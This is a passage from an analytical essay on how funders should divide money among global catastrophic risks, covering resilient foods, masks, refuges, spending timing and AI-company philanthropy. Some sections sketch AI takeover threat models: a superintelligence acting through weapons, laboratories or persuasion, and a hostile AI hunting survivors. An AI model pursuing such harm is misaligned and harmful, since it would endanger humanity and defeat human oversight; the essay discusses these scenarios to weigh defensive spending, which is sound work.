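*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, 2025) describes three trends that may have made the world more vulnerable: countries are more closely connected, food production relies on a small number of staple grains, and most people depend on technology that no individual fully understands. Connections help with small shocks, since a region with a good harvest can feed one with a bad harvest, but they also let large failures spread. Similarly, tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do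 fall, they all fall at once.

Arnscheidt also discusses latent risk, which causes no harm until something else activates it. Interrupted geoengineering is one example. Another is that people have already used most of the easily accessible coal and oil, which might stop survivors of a collapse from industrialising again.

These ideas can help identify dangers that a list of hazards would miss. In a comment on Deogin's talk, Haydn Belfield gave the example of New Zealand, which grows plenty of food but moves it by road and has closed its only oil refinery. A disaster overseas that cut off fuel could leave people hungry even after a good harvest. But neither Deogin nor Arnscheidt gives a way to calculate how much to spend on each weakness, and Deogin admits he does not know how to reconcile his approach with setting priorities.

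Deogin's dispute with John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change, shows the difficulty. Halstead argues that, in economic models, climate change lowers GDP by about 1–5% compared with a world without it, and that people would still become richer. Deogin thinks such analyses may miss how one failure leads to another. He also thinks that claiming a danger can't contribute much to existential risk requires stronger evidence than claiming that it plausibly could.

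Deogin is right that a modest estimate of economic losses is weak evidence against a chain of famine, migration and war. But showing that such a chain is possible doesn't show that it is likely. If funders treated every plausible chain as a serious risk until somebody disproved it, they could hardly rule anything out.

In reply to the talk, Ord said that both approaches are useful, but that he prefers to start with a simple model and add complexity only to fix an obvious fault. Funders can do the same when they set budgets. Suppose a pandemic project would remove 0.10 points of risk and a nuclear project would remove 0.08, so the pandemic project looks better. If the nuclear project also makes war less likely, and so removes 0.04 points of pandemic risk, its total is 0.12 and it should come first.

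A funder can keep separate budgets for pandemics and nuclear war and add a correction for the link between them. This works when that link is much larger than the others, but not when many moderate links add up or when several failures that would be harmless alone cause a disaster together.

Deogin cites researcher Anders Sandberg's picture of risks as a network, with the most connected risks at the centre and those with few connections at the far edge. A survey of dangerous asteroids is probably near the edge, so a funder can judge it mostly on its own. Work on the world's food supply is near the centre and needs a broader analysis. Baum (2021), in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, says that work on individual risks is still necessary but that there is an "acute shortage of cross-cutting analysis".

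### Which danger comes first

The order in which risks arrive affects the chance of surviving them all only when surviving one changes the danger from the next. For example, a safe advanced AI might help people prevent later pandemics and wars, but an earlier catastrophe could stop anyone from building it.

Suppose all other dangers together have a 0.2% chance of destroying humanity each year until advanced AI arrives. AI then has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe itself, but otherwise removes the other dangers. If it arrives in 10 years, the chance of survival is

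0.998¹⁰ × 0.9 = 88.2%.

If it arrives in 50 years, the chance is

0.998⁵⁰ × 0.9 = 81.4%.

Early arrival is better here only because the AI is equally dangerous in both cases. Late arrival would be better if the extra 40 years of safety research cut the AI risk from 10% to less than about 2.5%.

The order also affects the value of protection against other dangers. Over 50 years without advanced AI, a measure that halved the annual risk would cut the total risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. If a safe AI arrived after 10 years and removed these dangers, the measure would cut the total risk only from 2% to 1%. It would still be valuable, because people have to survive those 10 years to benefit from the AI.

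A disaster that people survive could raise or lower the risk from AI. A war might set back AI research and leave more time to make AI safe, or it might start an AI race in which governments ignore safety.

AI might also make biological attacks easier before it can prevent them. Sotos argues that highly capable biological software must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence by definition has to excel at biology too. This shows only that such software can't come later, since one system could gain all its abilities at about the same time. But if the software does come first, people will face the extra danger without a superintelligence to protect them. Sotos also dismisses rushing to build a benevolent superintelligence for protection, calling the idea a literal "deus ex machina".

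### Sotos's case for guarding the tools first

Sotos thinks the systems through which an AI would act deserve priority over the AI itself. A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world could not harm anyone. It would need what he calls peripheral systems, such as nuclear weapons, biological laboratories or a way of communicating with people. Similarly, Stalin could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and he could not have done so in Switzerland.

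People can already misuse many of these systems, so making them safer helps even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. It might also help protect against a superintelligence, which might need time to obtain equipment or materials however clever its plan. That delay would give people a chance to stop it.

Sotos uses his model to argue that superintelligence would add little risk. If 3,000 biologists can each end civilisation, adding an AI with the same annual chance of doing so as one biologist shortens the median survival time by 28 days. He also considers an AI with a 5% chance per year, equivalent to about 50,000 extra biologists. By his formula, that AI would cut the median from 231 years to about 13.

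That is a large change, but Sotos replies that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are a more likely and more immediate danger than software that tries to kill everyone. He adds that if people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, an AI could raise that chance by at most 1 percentage point.

This argument works only if the danger from people is already very high. If three thousand people each have a one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 26% per century, about eight times Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. On Ord's figures, AI could still add a great deal to the risk. Sotos also treats the AI as one more independent actor, although it might control several dangerous systems at once or help many of the existing actors.

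Some peripheral systems are also hard to restrict. Sotos counts communication as a peripheral system, for example, but an AI that can't communicate is of little use. Safer laboratories would not stop an AI from persuading people to do harm in other ways, so work on the AI itself is still necessary. His argument is a good reason to spend more on biosecurity, which can protect people from both human and AI attackers, but it doesn't show that concern about superintelligence is "possibly superfluous".

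## Measures that protect against several catastrophes at once

Better biosecurity protects people from both human and AI attackers, and some measures protect against an even wider range of dangers. Emergency food production, for instance, could keep people alive after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. When funders budget for each danger separately, such a measure doesn't clearly belong under any one of them, so funders need another way to work out its value.

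### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a danger must break through to kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, for example through safety rules that keep a pathogen inside a laboratory. Response stops it from becoming a severe global catastrophe, for example by containing an outbreak. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild.

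Call c the chance that prevention fails, g the chance that response then fails, and e the chance that resilience then fails as well. The risk of extinction is c × g × e. If these chances are 20%, 10% and 5%, the risk is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Halving the chance that any one of the three layers fails cuts the overall risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. A funder should therefore ask how much it would cost to halve each chance, since the layer most likely to fail is not necessarily the best one to strengthen.

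Extra money often reduces risk most when it goes to a layer of protection that has received little. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing some danger and $10 million on resilience to it, and every doubling of a layer's budget cuts its chance of failing by a tenth. An extra $10 million for resilience would remove 10% of the risk, while the same sum for prevention would remove about 0.15%. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar imbalance in nuclear risk, citing $2 billion for non-proliferation work by a single US agency in 2021, when less than $1 million had ever gone directly to preparing emergency foods for a nuclear winter.

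A layer may also receive little money because spending there achieves little. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, nobody can do much to stop the damage from spreading worldwide, so g is close to 1 and will stay there. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. If all three layers can be improved, diminishing returns are a reason to fund all of them only if the field has enough money to use up the cheapest improvements in one layer, so a small donor can reasonably pick one.

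The multiplication goes wrong if a funder estimates each layer separately and the layers tend to fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that the world will be badly governed, in which case the layers fail with probabilities of 38%, 19% and 9.5%. In a well-governed world, the figures are 2%, 1% and 0.5%. The averages are still 20%, 10% and 5%, but the risk is

(0.5 × 0.38 × 0.19 × 0.095) + (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.005) = 0.34%.

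That is more than three times the 0.1% that the averages suggest, and almost all of it comes from the badly governed world.

Resilience may also be nearly useless against a hostile AI that hunts down survivors. If e is close to 1 for such an AI and hard to reduce, the money should go to preventing the attack or stopping it early.

### Adding up the benefits

To value a shared measure, a funder can multiply each risk by the fraction of it that the measure would remove, add up the results and divide by the cost. The right comparison is with the targeted measure that removes the most risk per dollar.

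For example, a $50 million programme might cut the existential risk from engineered pandemics by 1% and the risks from nuclear war and supervolcanoes by 5% each. On Ord's estimates of those risks, it would remove

(3.3% × 0.01) + (0.1% × 0.05) + (0.01% × 0.05) = 0.0385 percentage points.

A programme that cost the same but cut only the pandemic risk, by 2%, would remove 0.066 points. It would be the better buy even though it left the other two risks unchanged. The number of catastrophes a measure covers can therefore be misleading, because most of its value may come from reducing the largest risk.

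The sum should also include any harm the measure does, such as raising the chance of war. If two measures protect against the same danger, the second has less risk left to remove.

### Resilient foods

The world stores roughly half a year's food. If smoke from cities burned in a war blocked the sun for five years, by one estimate about 90% of the war's survivors would die, assuming no aid, migration or further fighting. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, and doing it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime.

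Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce in such conditions. They include mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre, seaweed, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The same preparations could help after an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, and after smaller shocks such as a new crop disease or simultaneous bad harvests on several continents.

Denkenberger and colleagues compared research and planning for these foods with AI safety. They ran a model 32,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. One version of the model relied on a survey of researchers for the hardest questions, and the other on the judgement of Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper. The table shows the average inputs.

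| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the work stays useful | 20 | About 75 |
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | About 0.6% | About 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 30% | 20% |
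| Annual chance of a sudden 10% fall in food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of long-term potential lost in such a fall | 13% | 0.03% |

Multiplying Sandberg's averages for nuclear war gives a rough idea of the benefit:

0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.5%.

So $40 million would save about half a percent of everything humanity could become, which would be extraordinarily cheap.

The model used an average existential risk from AI of about 5%. It assumed that doubling all the work on AI safety would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, that about 500 researchers would be working on the problem when dangerous systems arrived, and that each extra researcher would cost $6 million over a career. The comparison was with a dollar given to AI safety after the field had received $3 billion.

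In the survey version of the model, the next dollar spent on resilient foods did 400 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, and the hundred-millionth dollar did 6 times as much. With Sandberg's inputs, the ratios were 100 and about 3 or 4. The modelled probability that resilient foods were the better use of the money was 98–99% for the next dollar and 84–93% for the hundred-millionth.

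The paper's authors had an interest in this result, because one of them, David Denkenberger, co-founded ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies resilient foods and would be an obvious recipient of the money. ALLFED also ran the survey. Only 8 of the 32 researchers it contacted replied, and four of those were affiliated with ALLFED, including two of the paper's authors. The paper discloses all this and says the likely biases favour resilient foods. Sandberg's version is one author's opinion, though his colleagues say they did not show him the survey version's inputs.

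The Unjournal posted three reviewers' evaluations with the preprint *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. One reviewer called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent roughly 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The same reviewer complained that the paper never compared resilient foods with doing nothing, so a weak case for AI safety could make resilient foods look good. The authors replied that their cost estimate was probably too low and that they had since raised it. If the work cost ten times as much in Sandberg's version of the model, the average dollar spent on resilient foods would do only about as much good as one spent on AI safety. Replacing the model's 5% risk from AI with Ord's 10% would roughly halve all the cost-effectiveness ratios.

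*Speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food*, a quick study of pilot projects for producing these foods, estimates that removing 0.01 percentage points of existential risk would cost about $260 million, while Sandberg's averages imply less than $1 million. The $260 million estimate is extremely rough, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, and pilots are only one part of preparing. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to rely on the paper's ratios.

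Another dispute is about when people would need these foods. *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter*, a report by the research group CEARCH, argues that trade, aid and simple changes to farming could feed everyone in many scenarios. Resilient foods would be needed only if trade broke down or the cooling was extreme, and those conditions would also make it hard to build new food industries. Vasco Grilo, who reviewed the report, calculated from its model that a policy affecting only resilient foods would prevent less than 1% as many deaths as one that also improved trade and farming.

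ALLFED replied that a 1% fall in food output raises prices by around 7%, so foods that could supply 19% of the world's calories would save many lives even in a smaller crisis. It also counts moving crops to more suitable places as a resilient food measure, and one of its 2025 studies found that this could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a resilient food. CEARCH would spend the next dollar on persuading governments to plan for distribution, trade and changes to farming. This seems sensible because those plans would be useful in both mild and severe crises.

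Research is still needed. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* recommends field trials that imitate the conditions of a nuclear winter. Many of the industrial foods would be hard to make if the war destroyed electricity supplies. In a companion paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger and colleagues were only 50–88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparing for such a loss of power would do more good than spending on AI safety.

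Preparing to survive a nuclear winter might also make leaders less afraid of starting one, or make a rival think a country was preparing for war. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that the first effect would cancel 4% of the benefit in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's. They base this partly on weak evidence, namely how much the superpowers reduced their arsenals after scientists warned of nuclear winter. Broader work on food security is less likely to have this problem.

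In 2025, ALLFED halved its budget after the Survival and Flourishing Fund cut its support, so an extra dollar may do more good there than before.

### Protective equipment and clean indoor air

A good mask or air filter can block an airborne pathogen nobody has seen before, whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack. A vaccine works against one pathogen or a few similar ones, and scientists have to identify the pathogen before they can design the vaccine.

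Even modest protection can greatly reduce infections because epidemics grow by multiplication. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air halves transmission, the figure is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If each person infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. These figures assume that people catch the disease only through filtered air. Filters in offices would do less against a disease that spreads mostly at home.

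Better equipment reduces the risk by more if AI helps attackers. Suppose again that the existential risk from an engineered pandemic is 2% without AI help and 3% with it. Equipment that halved the risk would remove 1 percentage point in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Restrictions that stopped AI models from helping attackers would remove 1 point on their own. Doing both would reduce the risk from 3% to 1%. That is 2 points rather than the sum of 2.5, because the equipment would already have halved the danger that the restrictions remove. However, the equipment would still work if somebody got round the restrictions.

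Protective equipment can also keep a society running. In an extreme pandemic, power station workers might be too ill or too frightened to come to work, and if the power failed, food and water supplies could fail too. ALLFED has compared the supply of highly protective equipment with how much workers in vital sectors would need. It has also studied whether countries could improvise air filters from existing panel filters and the large dust filters used at coal plants. Some countries could meet their needs within a year, but that would be too slow in a fast-spreading pandemic, so they would also need other methods, such as ultraviolet light or germ-killing vapours. This delay is a reason to build stocks in advance.

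Coefficient Giving is expanding its biosecurity grants, and Blueprint Biosecurity specialises in physical defences, so a donor should ask what work these two would leave undone. Masks and filters do little against the other dangers on Ord's list, but he ranks engineered pandemics second only to AI, so a measure that protects only against pandemics can still compete with much broader ones.

### Refuges

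A refuge protects a small group that could rebuild if everyone else died. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground shelters that are permanently occupied. They would be most useful against a pandemic, which people carry from place to place, and could also help if the climate became too harsh for farming. They would be a weak defence against an AI or a human group looking for survivors.

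Nick Beckstead, who has also studied refuges, objects that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of this protection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pandemic kills everyone on the main landmasses, and that in 95% of those cases some isolated group would survive and rebuild anyway. If a new refuge would work in half of the remaining cases, it would remove

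0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025, or 0.025 percentage points.

Without the isolated groups, it would remove twenty times as much.

The case for a refuge therefore depends on how likely those groups are to survive and rebuild without it. A well-equipped refuge might still help in the other 95% of cases by preserving tools and knowledge that a remote village would lack.

Whole countries can serve as refuges too. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well places would withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, found no place that could withstand all seven. Australia did best across the widest range but would still need to trade and cooperate with other countries. The features that help can also conflict. An isolated island may escape a pandemic but run short of imported fuel or medicine, so a donor might do more by helping such a place make essential goods than by digging a new shelter.

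### Cooperation and collective decisions

Better cooperation between countries could strengthen all three layers by helping governments avoid wars, contain outbreaks and share food after a disaster. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) make a similar case for improving how groups pool information and reach decisions. They compare this to giving a tightrope walker a balancing pole, which helps against both a gust of wind and a shaking rope.

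The possible benefit is large. In the earlier example with good and bad government, lowering the chance of bad government from 50% to 49% would remove about 2% of the extinction risk. If it reduced the risk from every danger by the same proportion, few targeted measures could match it. But nobody knows how much it would cost to make the world's governments even slightly better.

Yang and Sandberg's evidence comes mostly from small groups and forecasting. In experiments, groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation in their performance. How members interacted mattered more than how clever they were, and groups did better when everyone spoke for about the same amount of time. In another experiment, a market where people bet on disease rates predicted them better than extrapolation from past trends did.

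These findings might help an expert panel or a pandemic planning team, but they are weak evidence about negotiations between nuclear powers, whose interests conflict. Pooling opinions also has limits on questions about unprecedented events, as the lasting disagreements in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show. Closer ties between countries can also help large failures spread.

### Broad or targeted work

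Supporters of broad work argue that nobody knows which catastrophe will come first, or whether it is on the current list. Food reserves and competent governments would be useful in many unforeseen cases. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources and better institutions for facing a threat of extinction.

A targeted measure can be better than a broad one even when the causes of risk are uncertain. Suppose a targeted measure would cut AI risk by 2%. AI makes up 60% of the total risk on Ord's figures and 38% on the superforecasters', so the measure would remove about 1.2% or 0.8% of the total, respectively. A funder who gives the two sources equal weight should expect to remove about 1%, and should prefer a broad measure at the same price only if it would cut the total by more than that. Broad measures look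 better as the risk becomes more evenly spread across many dangers, or if much of it comes from unidentified dangers, which nobody can target.

Broad work is also harder to evaluate. A team can measure how many particles a mask blocks, but if a new diplomatic forum opens and no war follows, the forum may not have prevented one. Funders can partly address this by checking intermediate results, such as whether a government adopts a food plan or responds faster in an exercise. They still have to judge whether those results make a catastrophe less likely or less deadly, and each extra step in the argument adds uncertainty.

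Many broad measures have other supporters. Governments pay for diplomacy and disaster planning because voters benefit from them in ordinary years. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that humanitarian aid, which they put at about $30 billion a year, could pay for resilient foods because 10% food shortfalls hit the poor hardest. If that is realistic, a donor concerned with extinction might only be funding work that would have happened anyway.

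Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether an extra dollar does more good when spent on single risks, on groups of similar risks or on the conditions behind them. Masks and clean air address a group of similar risks, since they work against many pathogens. Engineers can also measure their effects, which makes masks and clean air easier to justify than a general effort to improve government.

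A funder can also pay for only the part of a broad measure that others would neglect. Companies already build factories that turn natural gas into protein for fish feed, because they can sell the protein. They have little reason to plan how those factories would switch to making food for people during a nuclear winter, so a funder could pay for that plan alone.

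## Whether to act now or later

People working on any existential risk have to choose between acting early and acting with better information. For example, a plan for switching fish-feed factories to making human food is useful only if it is written before a nuclear war starts, but one written 40 years before the war may describe factories that closed long ago.

The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, and Ord compares this to being short-sighted in his essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may discover that another danger was larger, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Someone who starts nearer the time will know more and have better tools.

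Some work is worth more if it is done early. The sooner somebody notices that a field is training the wrong specialists, the less training is wasted. Skills, political influence and a well-run organisation built early are useful for more years. Recruitment can also compound, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.

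Ord gives another reason, though he is less sure of it. Some research has to go through many stages in order, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. The business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These are guesses, and he allowed that some early research is needed to find out whether a danger is real, or to make the subject respectable enough for other academics to work on it.

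The advice also assumed that most AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to transform the world, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. That median is about 12 years away, so the case for postponing specialist research on AI is weaker than it was. The case for waiting was never strong for dangers that could strike in any year. If nuclear war is equally likely every year, postponing a lasting protection by ten years mostly leaves people without it for that time.

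### An early date and a late date

When nobody knows the date of a danger, the early dates have a special claim on people working today, because only they can prepare for them. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turns this into a model. It assumes logarithmic returns, so an extra year of work does good in inverse proportion to all the work the field will have done by the time the danger arrives. Work aimed at an early arrival is then worth

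(p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

times as much as work aimed at a late one. Here p is the chance of each arrival date, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work done by then.

For example, a danger might have a 20% chance of arriving in 5 years and an 80% chance of arriving in 25. The field will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work by the early date and 10,000 by the late one. If today's work is equally relevant to both, the ratio is

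(0.2 / 0.8) × 1 × (10,000 / 1,000) = 2.5.

The next researcher should prepare for the early date, although it is only a quarter as likely as the late one, because that work does 2.5 times as much good in expectation. The ratio rises to 5 if work done now on the late date is half as relevant because researchers cannot foresee what will be needed. A researcher who waited six years and then did perfectly relevant work on the late date would still do only 40% as much good in expectation as one who prepared for the early date now. If work on both dates is equally relevant, the early date is the better target unless its probability is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

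In this example, work aimed at the early date turns out to be useless four times out of five. Cotton-Barratt suspects that people avoid such work because they hate looking silly afterwards, which would mean that early dates get too little attention.

He applied the model to AI arriving within 20 years, compared with 20 to 70 years away, using estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians gave

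0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

in favour of the early period. The researchers disagreed so much that this settles little. Taking their lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, and taking their highest gives 153.

A second version of the model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in everything done so far makes the total permanently 1% higher. The amount of future work then no longer affects the comparison, which depends only on the probabilities and on how much work each problem has already had. The medians gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for the late period was worth about 1.5 times as much as work for the early period. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two versions. Both versions fit Ord's advice quite well, because preparing for a late date mostly means attracting people, while preparing for an early one means doing the research.

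More than half of Cotton-Barratt's early period has now passed, so his inputs are out of date. Ord still wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, but he thinks specialists in AI risk already focus heavily on that case and may have gone too far. If it came in 2035, different politicians and companies might be in charge, and plans built around the current ones would lose much of their value. Slow projects would have had time to produce results. Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 and which encourages people to donate part of their income, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later.

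### What waiting does to money

Money is easier to redirect than expertise, so a donor who saves it avoids much of the short-sightedness problem. Savings also earn a return. Ord mentions a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to double the money in two or three decades. But before the donor spends the money, other donors may fund the best opportunities, or the catastrophe may happen.

Take a donor who invests $1 million for ten years at 5% above inflation, which turns it into $1.63 million. Spending in the field triples over the decade, so with logarithmic returns each dollar does a third as much good. There is also a 20% chance that some decisive event arrives before the donor spends anything. Compared with giving now, waiting is worth

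1.63 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.43.

Waiting ten years is better only if the donor expects to learn enough in that time to make the money at least 2.3 times as effective. If spending in the field stayed level, waiting would do 1.3 times as much good as giving now (1.63 × 0.8), even if the donor learned nothing. The case for waiting is therefore stronger in nuclear risk, which has lost its largest funder, than in AI safety, where funding is growing fast. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an older analysis, concludes that funders should probably be spending more on AI safety now.

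### Money that nobody spends in time

A large funder may still have most of its money when the decisive event comes. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out what this means for small donors. The post is about funding displacement, in which one donor's gift causes another to give less to the same recipient.

In the model, a large funder will make sure that charity A is fully funded this year. If a small donor gives A $1,000, the large funder gives $1,000 less and keeps it for A in later years. The funder spends a fixed share f of its original capital each year. If advanced AI arrives after t years and makes money useless, the funder will by then have spent a fraction

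min(f × t, 1)

of what it saved. With f at 5% and t at 8 years, the fraction is 0.4. The small donor's $1,000 has in effect bought $400 of work at A, and the other $600 is still sitting in the funder's account. The donor would do better to give to any charity that the large funder won't support and that is more than 40% as cost-effective as A.

The post applied this to Open Philanthropy's giving to global health, with inputs from about 2022. With a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039, a gift to a charity that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway was worth 55% of its apparent value. With a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030, it was worth 35%. The post expressed confidence that the effect is real but expected it to be smaller than this. A commenter objected that the world might change slowly after AGI arrives, leaving the funder time to spend the rest. Allowing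 for this added about 5 percentage points.

The funder might also speed up its spending, which the model rules out. Still, the model fits AI safety in 2026 fairly well. Coefficient Giving is short of grantmakers, so a small donor who pays for something it would have funded may only leave it with more unspent money. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* suggests giving to partisan organisations and political candidates instead, because some of them can't accept certain kinds of institutional money.

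Money saved until after AGI might also be useful. In the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss paying for AI labour during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. If a dollar could then buy far more research than it does today, without needing a human grantmaker to direct it, funders would have a good reason to save some money. But those savings would be worth nothing if a catastrophe came first, and they couldn't fund the earlier work that might have prevented it.

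### The gifts expected from AI shareholders

Funders faced this choice on an unusual scale in 2026. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the charitable commitments of the company and its employees at about $144 billion, based on the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. On 19 November, at around $95 a share, they were worth $156 billion. Neither total includes the cofounders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares.

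| Source of money | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74bn | Holds its shares, but Anthropic has announced no timetable for grants |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | About $70bn | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Seven cofounders' pledge | $112bn at the $83 offer price | Revocable, with no recipients or dates; limits on selling last up to a year |
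| Gift for San Francisco Bay Area charities | $50m | The first $500,000 has reached charities |
| Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards | $40m | Given during 2026, as political spending rather than charity |

Anthropic has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at non-profits. But in Canelakes's account, only about $40.5 million had clearly reached its recipients, about 0.03% of the $144 billion. Even after employees can give their shares away, many may put them into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that don't have to pay out each year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

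Less is known about gifts from OpenAI's shareholders. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, calls Anthropic the first dedicated frontier AI lab to go public, so OpenAI had not listed its shares by 20 November. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both companies list.

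Nobody knows how much would go to existential risks, and global health charities and animal welfare groups are preparing to approach the same donors. But if only 5% of $40 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would receive another $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the funding expected for it in 2026. Under the logarithmic model, that would roughly halve the value of the next dollar.

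### Spending ahead of the money

A funder that expects other donors to give more later should spend more before they do. Suppose it has $1 billion for the next two years, and other donors will give nothing in the first year and $1 billion in the second. Splitting its money equally would give the field $0.5 billion and then $1.5 billion, so the last dollar would do three times as much good in the first year as in the second. Spending everything in the first year would give the field $1 billion in each year. But if the other donors never give, the field will have nothing in the second year, and the groups that grew in the first may have to close.

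Coefficient Giving is acting on part of this reasoning. Berger said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because it wants to "spend faster". In global health, its *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes a temporary surge meant to smooth out funding and create organisations that can distribute the new money well. Coefficient Giving is offering up to $10 million to develop a new fund and $10–50 million or more to expand an existing one. It prefers funds that could eventually give away at least $300 million over three to five years.

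In AI safety, Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. For pandemics, Coefficient gave a different reason for hurrying, writing in *Open Thread 428* that the window for reducing the risk from engineered pathogens "may be short". A short window would justify spending early even if no new donors were coming.

Ord recommends early work such as building capacity, and the field has little capacity now. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do that job. *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on American AI politics, warns that money arriving too fast could also do harm. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and large donations to them from new donors could provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject. The essay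 recommends that donors develop a wider range of groups before the money arrives.

### If AI company values fall

All these plans depend on share prices. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the cofounders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October at Anthropic's last private valuation. Less than a month later it was worth $112 billion at the offer price, and it could shrink as quickly.

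In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks AI safety funders how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher if anything, but this is a weak forecast. Chen also suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who already fund much of the field, hold much of their wealth in AI, so existing and new donors could lose money at the same time.

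AGI safety work has lost a major funder before. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* named the FTX Foundation and Open Philanthropy as crucial funders of the field. The FTX Foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022.

Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less in a world where AI had stalled. On the logarithmic model, that is true only if the risk falls by a larger proportion than the funding. If a crash halved AI risk but cut safety funding by 80%, each remaining dollar would do

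0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

times as much good as before. A crash might not reduce the risk at all. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival. And if the same donors also cut their pandemic grants by 80%, each dollar left for pandemics would do five times as much good, because the danger from pathogens would be unchanged.

The same model weakens the case for holding AI shares as insurance. The shares should rise when AI advances quickly, which may be when the danger is greatest and a donor most wants money. But other safety donors would be richer too. If the risk doubled while the field's funding grew fivefold, a dollar would do only 40% as much good. Donors who care about the field's total funding therefore have a reason to move some of their wealth out of AI, or pay for several years of a group's work in advance while share prices are high. Most of Anthropic's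 employees can't do either with their shares before spring 2027, and a charity that hires staff on the strength of their pledges is also betting on the share price.

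## Dividing work between organisations and deciding when duplication is worth having

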